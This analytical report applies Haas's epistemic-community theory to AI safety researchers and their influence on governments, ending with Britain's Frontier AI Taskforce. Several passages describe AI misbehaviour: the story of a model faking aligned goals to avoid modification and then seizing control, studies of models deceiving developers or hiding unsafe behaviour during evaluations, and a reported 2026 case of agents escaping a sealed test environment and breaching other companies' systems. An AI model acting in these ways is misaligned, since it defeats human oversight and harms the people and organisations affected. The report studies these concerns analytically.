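# AI Safety Researchers as an Epistemic Community: How They Came to Influence Government Policy

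## What an epistemic community is and how its influence is tested

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of what counts as knowledge, and a policy that they want governments to adopt. Political scientists developed the idea to explain who tells officials what their interests are when the officials do not understand a technical problem. A trade minister knows without advice that her country would like cheaper oil, but she needs an expert to tell her whether it would gain from banning a refrigerant, because the answer depends on chemical reactions ten miles up in the atmosphere. By explaining those reactions, the expert does much to determine what the country wants.

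AI safety researchers may be a recent example of an epistemic community. They study how advanced AI systems could cause grave harm, for instance by escaping the control of the companies that build them, and how to prevent it. Since 2022, people from this field have advised ministers, staffed new government institutes and sponsored bills in American states. Determining how far their beliefs, rather than other factors, shaped what governments did is much harder than deciding whether they are an epistemic community.

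### Haas's definition

The usual definition of an epistemic community comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, in *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Members of such a community have recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. They may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. They are a community because they share four things. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), also by Haas, illustrates all four with the case of the scientists and officials who pressed for limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, because they damage the ozone layer.

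The members share principled beliefs, meaning beliefs about what is good or right that give them a reason to act. The ozone group believed, roughly, that governments should protect the stratosphere and public health even at a cost to industry. A scientist from a non-governmental organisation told Haas in a 1988 interview that the other side were "Martians" with a different standard of values.

Members of an epistemic community share causal beliefs. For example, in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere, where it acts as a catalyst, destroying ozone without being used up. A belief of this kind leads almost directly to a policy.

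Members of an epistemic community share tests of validity, the group's own standards for telling good evidence from bad. The ozone scientists relied on computer models that projected ozone concentrations a hundred years ahead. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes take place in the stratosphere, and most models included about 150 of these or fewer, so the projections depended heavily on the modellers' judgement of which simplifications were sound. The projections also depended on the assumed growth in CFC emissions, with effects on public health 90 percent greater at 2.5 percent growth a year than at 1.2 percent. In 1987 the UN Environment Programme held a meeting where scientists applied a shared test of validity directly, by comparing their models' projections under different control strategies.

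Members of an epistemic community also share a policy enterprise, a set of practical measures to which they apply their professional skills, presumably because they think people will be better off. The ozone group wanted rules on CFCs. Michael McElroy, an atmospheric scientist at Harvard, expressed both the causal belief and the policy aim when he testified to Congress in October 1987. He told senators that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial chlorine played a part in the Antarctic ozone losses, and that he saw a need for immediate further cuts.

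Officials as well as researchers can belong to an epistemic community. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the people in Haas's account, lists two State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, alongside the chemists and physicists.

Haas deliberately left truth out of his definition of an epistemic community. He writes that such groups supply consensual knowledge, which is accepted belief that may turn out to be mistaken. He wanted to explain their political influence and took no position on whether their advice was correct, so calling a group an epistemic community neither praises nor criticizes its science.

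### From a shock to a post in government

Haas names three dynamics: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. They are easiest to follow as a sequence.

The process often starts with a shock, such as a failed policy, an accident or an alarming scientific report. Officials discover that they lack the facts of the situation, or the general knowledge to predict where each course of action would lead. They may be able to list the possible outcomes but not estimate how likely each one is. A shock also disrupts ordinary politics. Leaders who cannot tell who will gain or lose from a decision cannot tell who their allies are, and standing procedures may stop working. Sometimes the experts cause the shock themselves, when their findings reach the news and alarm both politicians and the public.

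The officials then look for advice. They need somebody to explain how a physical or social process works and what will follow from acting on it or leaving it alone, which they cannot learn from raw data or from guesses at another government's intentions. Haas calls this explanation interpretation, and the experts' own view of the world shapes it. The experts can set out causes, show how one problem affects others, help a government or a faction within it see where its interests lie, and work out the details of a policy. They can also rule options out, which may be the most powerful thing they do, since a minister may never hear of an option that her advisers have already declared unworkable.

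Haas acknowledges that officials seek expert advice for mixed reasons. Some politicians want advice that will legitimate a policy they have already chosen, or someone to share the blame if it goes wrong. He maintains that experts brought in for such reasons may still move policy towards goals that the politicians did not start with.

Institutionalisation comes last. Officials delegate work to the experts, members of the community take posts in ministries, regulators, advisory bodies and international secretariats, and their beliefs become part of how officials there think. Adler and Haas conclude in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992) that a community's influence persists mainly through the institutions it helps to create. Once a belief has a budget and staff behind it, it can outlast the emergency that led the government to adopt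 it. Haas expects such a group to keep its place until a later crisis casts doubt on its advice. Ideas can also spread from one government to others. The ozone community influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, and this changed the circumstances in which every other government and firm had to decide.

### Telling experts from lobbyists

Many groups give governments technical advice. Haas sorts them in a figure by whether their members share principled beliefs and whether they share causal beliefs.

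| | Causal beliefs shared | Causal beliefs not shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principled beliefs shared | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| Principled beliefs not shared | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

Members of a profession share methods and knowledge but want different policies. Economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesian economists, who work for particular policies based on a particular theory, may be an epistemic community. Members of an interest group share a cause but not an account of how the world works, and agencies mostly look after their missions and budgets. The special issue's study of whaling covered three of these types of group, all involved in the same question: scientists who study whales, managers of the whaling industry, and environmental campaigners. A companion version of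 the figure replaces causal beliefs with whether the knowledge base is agreed or disputed, and sorts the groups in much the same way.

The distinctions in the table are less clear in practice. Many campaigners hold firm causal beliefs, and an industry lobby can employ people who agree about the chemistry. Haas therefore adds a test of behaviour. If members of an epistemic community met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, they would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. The political scientist Claire Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, takes this to mean that a community cannot lose its causal beliefs or its tests of validity, because without them it has no authority to give advice.

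The test is a good one, but it is hard to run because it depends on what people would do in a situation that may never arise. Evidence seldom contradicts a belief clearly or all at once. Haas also observes in the same article that members' ties to one another give moral support to people with marginal beliefs and inhibit individuals from recanting, so the ties that sustain a community also make it more likely to fail the test.

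Even in the ozone case, scientific opinion on CFCs shifted several times, as the philosopher of science Maureen Christie recounts, and in 1978 scientists agreed only that there was a potentially serious but unconfirmed danger. Roger Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, argues that governments still took significant policy action between 1974 and 1984. If he is right, a settled consensus cannot have prompted that action. For a community that is still active, it is more practical to look for smaller signs: whether members have published results that hurt their own side's case, toned down a forecast, or dropped a proposal after the evidence for it weakened.

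### The five steps

Haas calls the research techniques straightforward but painstaking. There are five.

1. Identify the members. Names that keep turning up on delegation lists are a good start, as are the people who draft background reports or brief the diplomats.
2. Establish what they believe. Early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches, biographical accounts and interviews all help. The early material is the most useful, because it shows what people thought before anyone in power was listening. Where the members use formal models, a researcher can check whether the key variables and equations agree.
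3. Trace what they did, and show their influence on particular decision-makers at particular dates.
4. Find the outcomes that their influence foreclosed. These have to be credible alternatives, things that the government might really have done.
5. Try rival explanations for the same decisions.

Haas also compares countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and the years before, during and after its activity. For the ozone study, he conducted more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and read files from the UN Environment Programme and the State Department. Few researchers have followed this method. Dunlop found 638 works in 54 disciplines that cite Haas's 1992 introduction, and reports that authors rarely identify a community by its four features. They mostly use the term loosely for any group of experts who advise on policy.

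This report applies the same five steps to each case, from Britain to the US Congress, and the last two matter most. It is fairly easy to show that certain experts advised a government and that the policy then resembled what they wanted. Both would also be true if the minister had already made up her mind and hired experts who agreed with her. We can tell the two situations apart only by examining the alternatives to the policy and the other explanations for the choice. Dunlop warns that experts do most of their work early, while a problem is still taking shape, so a study that begins with the formal decision can miss it. They may also return years later, when officials review how the policy has gone.

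### What later work changed

Haas's framework changed little in its first twenty years. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Mai'a Cross (2013) tried to loosen it in several ways. Earlier writers had mostly asked whether a community existed, while Cross asks how strong it is. She hypothesizes that a cohesive community will persuade more people than a divided one, and she proposes four measures of cohesion: how members were selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. She sets no threshold for any of these measures. Her best example is of senior military officers from European Union member states. When their capitals send instructions that would break a consensus the officers have already reached, some stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

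Cross argues that professionalism, more than science, binds epistemic communities together, so she counts generals, ambassadors and clergy among them. She excludes a group of activists for a free Tibet because moral conviction, rather than professional expertise, motivates them. She includes communities inside government, even some that a government brought together, provided their members come to act beyond their formal duties. She also plays down the role of crises, because she sees uncertainty in world politics as nearly constant and epistemic communities as always at work. In her account, those that officials consult in an emergency may have had to establish themselves long before it.

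Much of this is persuasive, especially the last point, but widening the membership makes the withdrawal test harder to apply. We can say roughly what finding would have undermined the ozone chemists' claims, but it is much less clear what finding would oblige an ambassador to withdraw from a debate. A community to which the test cannot apply looks much like a well-connected professional clique. The difficulty is not confined to diplomats and priests, since Cross reports that the strategists behind nuclear arms control had only hypothetical wars to reason from.

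Her review of other scholars' findings gives conditions that one can check. Experts tend to persuade when they have access to the top decision-makers, when they try to influence the terms of the first debate rather than the final decision, and when their rivals are less united. They are also more likely to persuade when they have respected quantitative data, when the problem concerns a natural system such as the atmosphere rather than a social one, and when their aims fit the norms of existing institutions.

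Olga Löblová, a political scientist who works on health policy, pointed out another weakness, which was that researchers had mostly chosen cases in which the experts succeeded. In *When Epistemic Communities Fail* (2018), she compared specialists who wanted Poland and the Czech Republic to set up agencies for health technology assessment, which weighs a treatment's benefits against its costs. Only Poland did. She explains the difference largely by demand from policymakers. Experts can have shared beliefs, a good reputation and contacts, and still have no influence if the people with the power to decide do not want what they offer. Her explanation is a useful corrective to accounts that attribute influence to the quality of the advice.

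Dunlop divides what officials learn into means, the knowledge that informs a policy, and ends, the objectives the policy serves. Experts may control both, one or neither. Her example of partial control is the Delors Committee, which planned Europe's monetary union. Political leaders already wanted the union, and the committee told them how to achieve it. She calls such communities governmental because decision-makers pick the members, and contrasts them with communities that formed on their own in the research world. If a government chose its experts to carry out a decision it had already made, they may have shaped many details without changing its mind.

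She also lists several reasons why officials might follow expert advice. They may update their beliefs on the evidence, or the experts may persuade them to adopt new norms (socialisation). They may also calculate that expert backing will give them a political advantage, want the air of authority that experts lend, or follow advice out of habit. These reasons can change over time. In her study of the dispute over hormones given to farm animals, calculation first brought European Commission officials and their experts together, and socialisation took over later. The dispute also shows that expert knowledge can harden a disagreement as well as settle one, because European and American experts read the same evidence differently and each side's reading served to justify its own government's policy.

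### Rival explanations

Haas's last step is to test other explanations. The simplest is that power explains the policy. Haas concedes that international and national power limits what any network of experts can do, and he cites a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War in which expert agreement was possible only in areas away from the main political fights. Three other explanations allow experts more influence but give them a different role.

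A policy network is the set of officials, experts, firms and campaigners who regularly deal with one another over a policy. According to policy network theory, decisions come out of these dealings, often well outside formal channels, and depend on who has regular contact with whom and what each side can offer. An expert's influence comes from being a trusted contact, whatever she believes. Haas complains that the literature on these networks describes who meets but doesn't establish what causal beliefs the participants share or how much their meetings change anything.

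The political scientist Paul Sabatier also grouped people by shared beliefs, but his groups include more than experts. His advocacy coalitions bring together people from different institutions, including legislators, officials, researchers, journalists and lobbyists, who share core policy beliefs and coordinate for years to get them adopted. A contested question usually has at least two coalitions. Their members will compromise on details but keep their core beliefs, and major policy change tends to come from events outside the field or from slow learning over a decade or more. Researchers supply a coalition with arguments. Faced with unwelcome evidence, Haas's experts would withdraw, while Sabatier's coalition members would find fault with the study. The two accounts can also describe different stages of the same process. James Sebenius, a scholar of negotiation who contributed to Haas's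 special issue, argued that a community has to bargain with people who do not share its beliefs in order to turn its natural coalition of believers into a winning coalition.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains policy change mostly by timing. Problems, proposals and politics usually develop separately. Occasionally, a problem becomes pressing when the political mood is favourable and a developed proposal is available, and a policy window briefly opens. People who have worked on a proposal for years then present it as a solution to that problem. Kingdon's window resembles Haas's shock, except that officials may already know what they want and only need a proposal to enact. On this account, experts shape what a policy says, but it passes because of luck and politics.

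Each account implies different evidence in the record. If officials described the problem one way before they met the experts and another way afterwards, and then acted on the new description, that favours Haas's account. If the proposal stayed unchanged for years and was adopted only after an election or a scandal, Kingdon's fits better. A long fight between two stable camps, each with its own experts, fits Sabatier's. Most cases will show some of each, and researchers then have to judge how much of the outcome each account explains.

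### Capture, co-production and the roles of experts

Haas writes, without apparent disapproval, that the ozone community's strategies ranged from persuading individuals to the "capture of various decision-making channels". Other scholars use "capture" as an accusation. In regulatory capture, an interested party deliberately steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In its subtler form, cultural capture, regulators come to share the views of people they identify with, admire or know socially, without any bribes or threats.

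A different objection is that all these accounts treat knowledge as something that experts finish first and officials use afterwards. *The role of expertise in governance processes* calls this the linear model, in which decision-makers change their practices in response to new information. Karen Litfin's book on the ozone negotiations disputed this model. According to a review, India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, she saw knowledge and power as acting on each other, and the epistemic community approach as only a partial explanation. The wider term for this is co-production, in which knowledge about a problem and the institutions that govern it develop together and shape each other. For example, a government laboratory that tests for a hazard also helps decide what counts as the hazard, and its findings then justify the laboratory's existence.

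In his work on science advice, Pielke names two roles that experts play when they speak to government. An issue advocate narrows the choices to a favoured policy, as a chemist does when she tells a committee that the evidence requires a ban. An honest broker widens or clarifies the choices and leaves the decision to the officials, as the chemist would if she set out a ban, a tax and a labelling rule, with the likely effects of each. By Haas's definition, members of an epistemic community want a particular policy, so most of them will be issue advocates at least some of the time, whatever they call themselves.

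## Do AI safety researchers fit the definition?

AI safety researchers fit Haas's definition fairly well on values and causal beliefs, and less well on tests of validity. On policy, they agree that governments should test advanced models and make companies disclose risks, but disagree about whether to stop building such models.

It is hard to say exactly who counts as an AI safety researcher. Haas could list the ozone group by name, but no degree or licence identifies the members of this one. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier thought the community could not be defined precisely, because people belong to it by sharing its concerns. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), considered the simplest definition, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition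 would include a study of racial bias in hiring software, and they found it in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

For Haas's purposes, it makes more sense to count only researchers who study how advanced AI could escape human control or help someone cause mass harm, and who want governments to act on these risks. They work at the companies that build the models, at non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, at universities and, since 2023, at government institutes. Donors, campaigners and sympathetic legislators are allies rather than members. Haas made the same distinction in his work on Mediterranean pollution, where several groups of natural scientists sided with the ecological epistemic community but shared only some of its beliefs.

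The definition also requires recognised expertise, and AI safety researchers were slow to gain that recognition. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, as "very fringe". Modern alignment research grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and established academics such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell later brought it to mainstream researchers. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott studied effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and that has funded and staffed much AI safety work. They found that its members rely on claims to technical expertise to justify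 their philanthropy, and that some want to redraw the boundaries of expert communities.

Many members now hold government posts, but this is poor evidence that their expertise is recognised. The theory is supposed to explain influence on government, so that influence can't also be used to show that the experts qualify as an epistemic community.

### Values and causal beliefs

Members share the value judgment that governments should protect people from an AI catastrophe even if this slows down a profitable technology, much as the ozone group put protecting the ozone layer ahead of the chemical industry's interests. Many effective altruists also believe that people in the far future matter a great deal, but people can want to prevent a catastrophe without believing that.

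The causal beliefs form a chain:

1. AI systems are gaining abilities quickly and may soon match or surpass people at most intellectual work.
2. Methods for making them do what people intend are improving more slowly.
3. Competition between companies and between countries makes each of them less cautious.
4. The resulting harm could be irreversible, up to human extinction.

Anyone who accepts all four beliefs has a reason to want government action before the harm occurs. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, gives some idea of how firmly members hold each belief. The interviewer warned that the counts are minimums, because not every topic came up in every conversation. He found the field more divided than an outsider might think.

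Members agreed on the general claim in the first link but disagreed about how and how quickly it would happen. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the day, while four expected something quite different. Four thought progress would probably become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Krueger found it highly plausible that the shift from manageable systems to "superhuman AI systems running amok" would take less than a month. Ajeya Cotra, another interviewee, expected it to take between several months and a couple of years. Events have since made the general claim easier to defend. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

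The field's best-known story concerns the second link. In it, a company builds a capable system whose goals differ slightly from those of its operators. The system pretends to share their goals so that nobody will modify it, and later seizes control because control would help it achieve almost any goal. Seven interviewees accepted this story to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it.

Among AI experts more broadly, belief in the second link varies with knowledge of the field's ideas. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 15 percent of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among those less familiar with the term, 41 percent agreed. The survey doesn't show whether learning the arguments persuaded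 people or whether people who were already worried were more likely to read them.

The third link is the least disputed. Krueger called the world's inability to solve coordination problems the fundamental issue, and four interviewees stressed recklessness at the leading companies. Some thought their own community had made the race worse by supporting those companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, makes the milder claim that racing may be against everyone's interests if it involves cutting corners on risk management.

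The choice of interviewees partly explains the agreement on the fourth link, since everyone the interviewer approached took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. But some expected a takeover, while others worried about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. The difference matters for policy because a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities might detect the risk of a takeover but would probably miss the other risks.

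### Tests of validity

Peter Haas requires only that a community have its own criteria for judging knowledge. He contrasts this with another political scientist, Ernst Haas, who expected epistemic communities to submit their beliefs to outside tests. AI safety researchers meet Peter Haas's standard much more easily than Ernst Haas's.

Their tests include evaluations, in which they give a model tasks and record what it does, and red-teaming, in which they attack a model to find its faults. They also argue at length online. Many post their results on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a web forum, because even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. Transformer, a publication whose main funder also pays for much AI safety research, describes a field where colleagues, friends and grant-makers overlap heavily and ideas don't get enough scrutiny. Krueger asked researchers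 outside universities why they avoided the usual venues, and one common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

For a pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The evidence is limited to ten papers and a single coder, and Navaie calculates that the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 percent. Still, it suggests that researchers in this field readily admit what they don't know but seldom check one another's work. The ozone modellers did better at checking, meeting in 1987 to compare their projections.

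### Pause, pace or continue

Members disagree most visibly about whether AI development should continue. In the interviews of 2023 and 2024, some called the campaign for a pause one of the community's mistakes. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on a public letter that called for a halt to work on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio backed the letter, arguing that researchers must first learn to design systems that are incapable of harming people.

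By the summer of 2026, a middle position had gained ground. In June, Anthropic became the first leading company to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). Because they asked for the means to slow down if it becomes necessary, one can sign the statement while believing that development should continue for now.

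Haas's fourth feature, a common policy enterprise, requires shared practical work but not support for the same bill, and testing models clearly qualifies. The *Singapore Consensus* also asks for better reporting by the leading developers, so that researchers can study the risks. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), which records a discussion outside the safety community about bringing behavioural research into AI policy, credits that community with the spread of national safety institutes and recurring summits. It attributes this success to measurable tests and to proposals that fit into existing regulation. This was the discussants' impression, and they did not test whether governments would have set up the institutes anyway.

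### How other scholars have used the term

Scholars who call AI researchers an epistemic community differ on whom they include and what they mean by the term. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, defined the community most broadly, including researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and some technology workers more generally. Its causes ranged from a ban on autonomous weapons to protests over sexual harassment at Google. He stated that its members had strong shared causal beliefs but did not specify them, and it is hard to see what causal belief would unite all those campaigns. By Haas's definition, this group looks more like an advocacy coalition or a labour movement.

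Belfield's second explanation was bargaining power, which has nothing to do with knowledge. AI specialists were scarce and expensive to replace, so their employers had to listen to them. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. "Pacing the Frontier" may draw on the same power, since the companies would struggle to replace its signatories.

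Hendrik Schopmans's *From Coded Bias to Existential Threat* (2022) covers rival experts who frame the problem of AI in different ways, from biased software to a danger to human survival. This approach is closer to Haas's because it allows for several groups of experts competing to define the problem for officials.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) took from Schopmans a definition based on shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and applied it to AI safety alone. They studied four sites:

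- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one community. The way it recruits people and the way it produces knowledge sustain each other. A student might read the forums, take career advice from an organisation in the movement, join an AI company and then write papers that other forum readers discuss. Members have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, and Ahmed and colleagues expected this to keep the community's ideas in public debate.

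Their account of how the community holds together is the most detailed of the four, and it explains why members might find it hard to change their minds. But they left out two parts of Haas's definition, the causal beliefs and the policy enterprise, and they aimed to explain how the community sustains itself rather than trace its effect on particular decisions. The study also appeared in an openly critical collection, whose introduction, as Tech Policy Press quoted it, argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications.

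Only the last of the four focused on influence over governments. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, Kalish (2025) found a community with many of the attributes Haas describes but no lasting influence in either country. He attributes this to great-power competition. American officials were receptive under President Biden but then turned towards deregulation and strategic rivalry, while China's government put its own priorities first. Kalish stays close to Haas's definition and shows that a group can fit it without changing policy. His cases end in 2024, before much of the American state legislation.

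### The rivalry with AI ethics

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. In 2020 Belfield listed their organisations alongside OpenAI as parts of one community, but *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes safety and ethics researchers as two separate communities. For that study, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written with whom. About 83 percent of collaborations were within one group, and 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two.

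The split may be less deep than those figures suggest. Among authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51 percent had published on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, where much AI safety research appears.

Ethics researchers commonly complain that speculation about extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers commonly reply that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Some organisations take a position between the two. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus when existing models already need governing. A third camp, which *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) calls accelerationists, regards regulation as premature and a threat to innovation.

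AI safety researchers can be an epistemic community even though a rival group of experts exists, just as the Keynesians could be one alongside other economists. The rival group also makes their influence easier to study. Haas's fourth step requires credible alternatives, and the policies that ethics researchers wanted meet that requirement where officials could have listened to ethics researchers but chose safety researchers instead.

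### The case against, and what models have done since

AI researchers arguably have no agreed knowledge base about catastrophic risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI, and the answers suggest that for most it is not an existential threat. This counts against any claim to speak for the whole profession, but it is a less serious objection under Haas's definition, which requires agreement within the community and explicitly allows intense internal debate. A researcher can also accept all four causal beliefs and still worry more about misinformation this year.

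AI safety researchers' reliance on forecasts is a more serious weakness. The ozone group also acted on a prediction. As Dunlop points out in a reply to one of Haas's critics, its members promoted the theory that CFCs destroy ozone before anyone had confirmed it, and warned that the damage could be irreversible if the United States waited for proof. AI safety researchers argue in the same way. But the ozone modellers could compare their equations reaction by reaction, while AI safety researchers have no shared model of that kind, and much of their disagreement about dates is a matter of judgement.

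Haas thought that collaboration among people with no material interests in common was strong evidence of an epistemic community, but many AI safety researchers are paid by the firms they want governments to regulate. This could bias them toward either understating or overstating the risks. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides, which would suppress alarming results. But companies can also gain from talk of catastrophe if they present themselves as the responsible builders.

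Until recently, AI safety researchers accused of speculation could respond mostly with theory and with laboratory studies of "scheming", in which models appeared to deceive their developers. In 2025, a group of critics argued that a small, close-knit set of authors had written most of these studies and risked reading too much into the models' behavior, as researchers studying language in apes had done in the 1970s.

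The events of 2026 are harder to dismiss. In July, as Axios reported, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, gone online and breached the systems of at least two other companies. In September the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called recent behaviour of this kind "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the New York State Assembly.

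Such incidents support the second link, since a leading developer failed to contain its own system, but they do not show that a failure would be irreversible. The *Singapore Consensus* states that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to avoid them. If so, those cases are better evidence that competition weakens caution than that the science is lagging.

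### Would they withdraw?

In an earlier version of his test, which Dunlop quotes, Haas wrote that members of an epistemic community who met anomalous data "would retract their advice or suspend judgement". For AI safety researchers, such data might be a stall in AI progress that lasted for years despite rising investment, capable models that behaved as intended through repeated attacks by outsiders, or companies that delayed profitable releases for safety reasons while their rivals went ahead. If failures stayed small and easy to correct for a long time, even as the models grew more capable, that would count against the fourth link.

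One of the community's own arguments could make Haas's test impossible to apply. Navaie notes that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. The concern is reasonable, but if members applied it without limit, no test result could count against the second link. They could avoid this by saying in advance which results would reassure them, such as good behaviour in tests that a model cannot recognise as tests.

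The record so far is mixed. In the 2023 and 2024 interviews, members readily listed the community's mistakes, including relying too much on theory and being too insular. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, had been one of the field's favourite research programmes, but Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on it. These are changes of tactics and method, which a campaign group might also make. It would be harder to find people who had retracted the causal beliefs themselves, because someone who stopped believing that advanced AI was dangerous would probably take a different job and so be left out of interviews with people who still believe it.

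## Britain: from a taskforce to a permanent institute

Britain was the first country to give AI safety researchers a government institution of their own. When Ian Hogarth took charge of it in June 2023, the technology department employed one specialist in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A year later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. In November 2026 the prime minister quoted its warnings about loss of control to a parliamentary committee. But the institute still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model for testing.

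### A change of purpose in spring 2023

On 29 March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper on AI that proposed that existing regulators apply five broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, in their own fields. It proposed no new regulator and, for the time being, no new law.

In April the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to spend. Foundation models are large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, and ministers mainly wanted Britain to have and use them. In the headline of its announcement, the government promised to help the country "build and adopt" the next generation of safe AI (cited in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*).

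Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, published an essay in the Financial Times that month called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He argued that a few companies were racing towards systems they did not know how to control, and that governments should step in. Also in April, Nitarshan Rajkumar paused his PhD to advise the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Days later, hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced in June that Britain would host a global summit, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

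By 12 June, Sunak was describing the £100 million as money for safety research, and he announced that the three companies would give the government early access to their models. He appointed Hogarth as the taskforce's chair a few days later. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating models (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2023).

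The taskforce's purpose therefore changed between late April and mid-June, before Hogarth had hired anyone. His recruits cannot have caused the change, but his essay, Rajkumar's advice and the extinction statement all came early enough to have contributed. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) credited Rajkumar with having "materially influenced" many of the government's investments in frontier AI safety. Hogarth wrote that report and was praising a colleague, so this isn't proof. But it identifies an expert, the minister he advised and the months in which he did so, which is the kind of evidence Haas's third step requires.

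### Recruits, advisers and partners

Hogarth measured his progress by the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. When he arrived, the only researcher had three years. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50, and *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023) gives a total of 150 by the end of October. The measure is odd, since ten people with five years each count the same as two with 25, but the growth was clearly fast.

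Many of the recruits came from the AI safety community. The first report named five of their previous employers, three of which were safety organisations (Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI). The other two were DeepMind and Microsoft. Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, became research director. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme.

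The advisory board was more mixed. Two of its first seven members, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers who worried about catastrophic risk. Three came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a senior doctor, and the vice-chair Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who was also Sunak's representative for the summit.

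The taskforce also brought in outside organisations. ARC Evals, now called METR, had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether they could replicate and adapt autonomously, which roughly means copying themselves to other computers and keeping themselves running without human help. The security firm Trail of Bits studied how AI might change cyberattacks, and the Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to design tests of social effects. By late October the taskforce had 11 partners, and techUK's *First progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and the British AI company Faculty among them.

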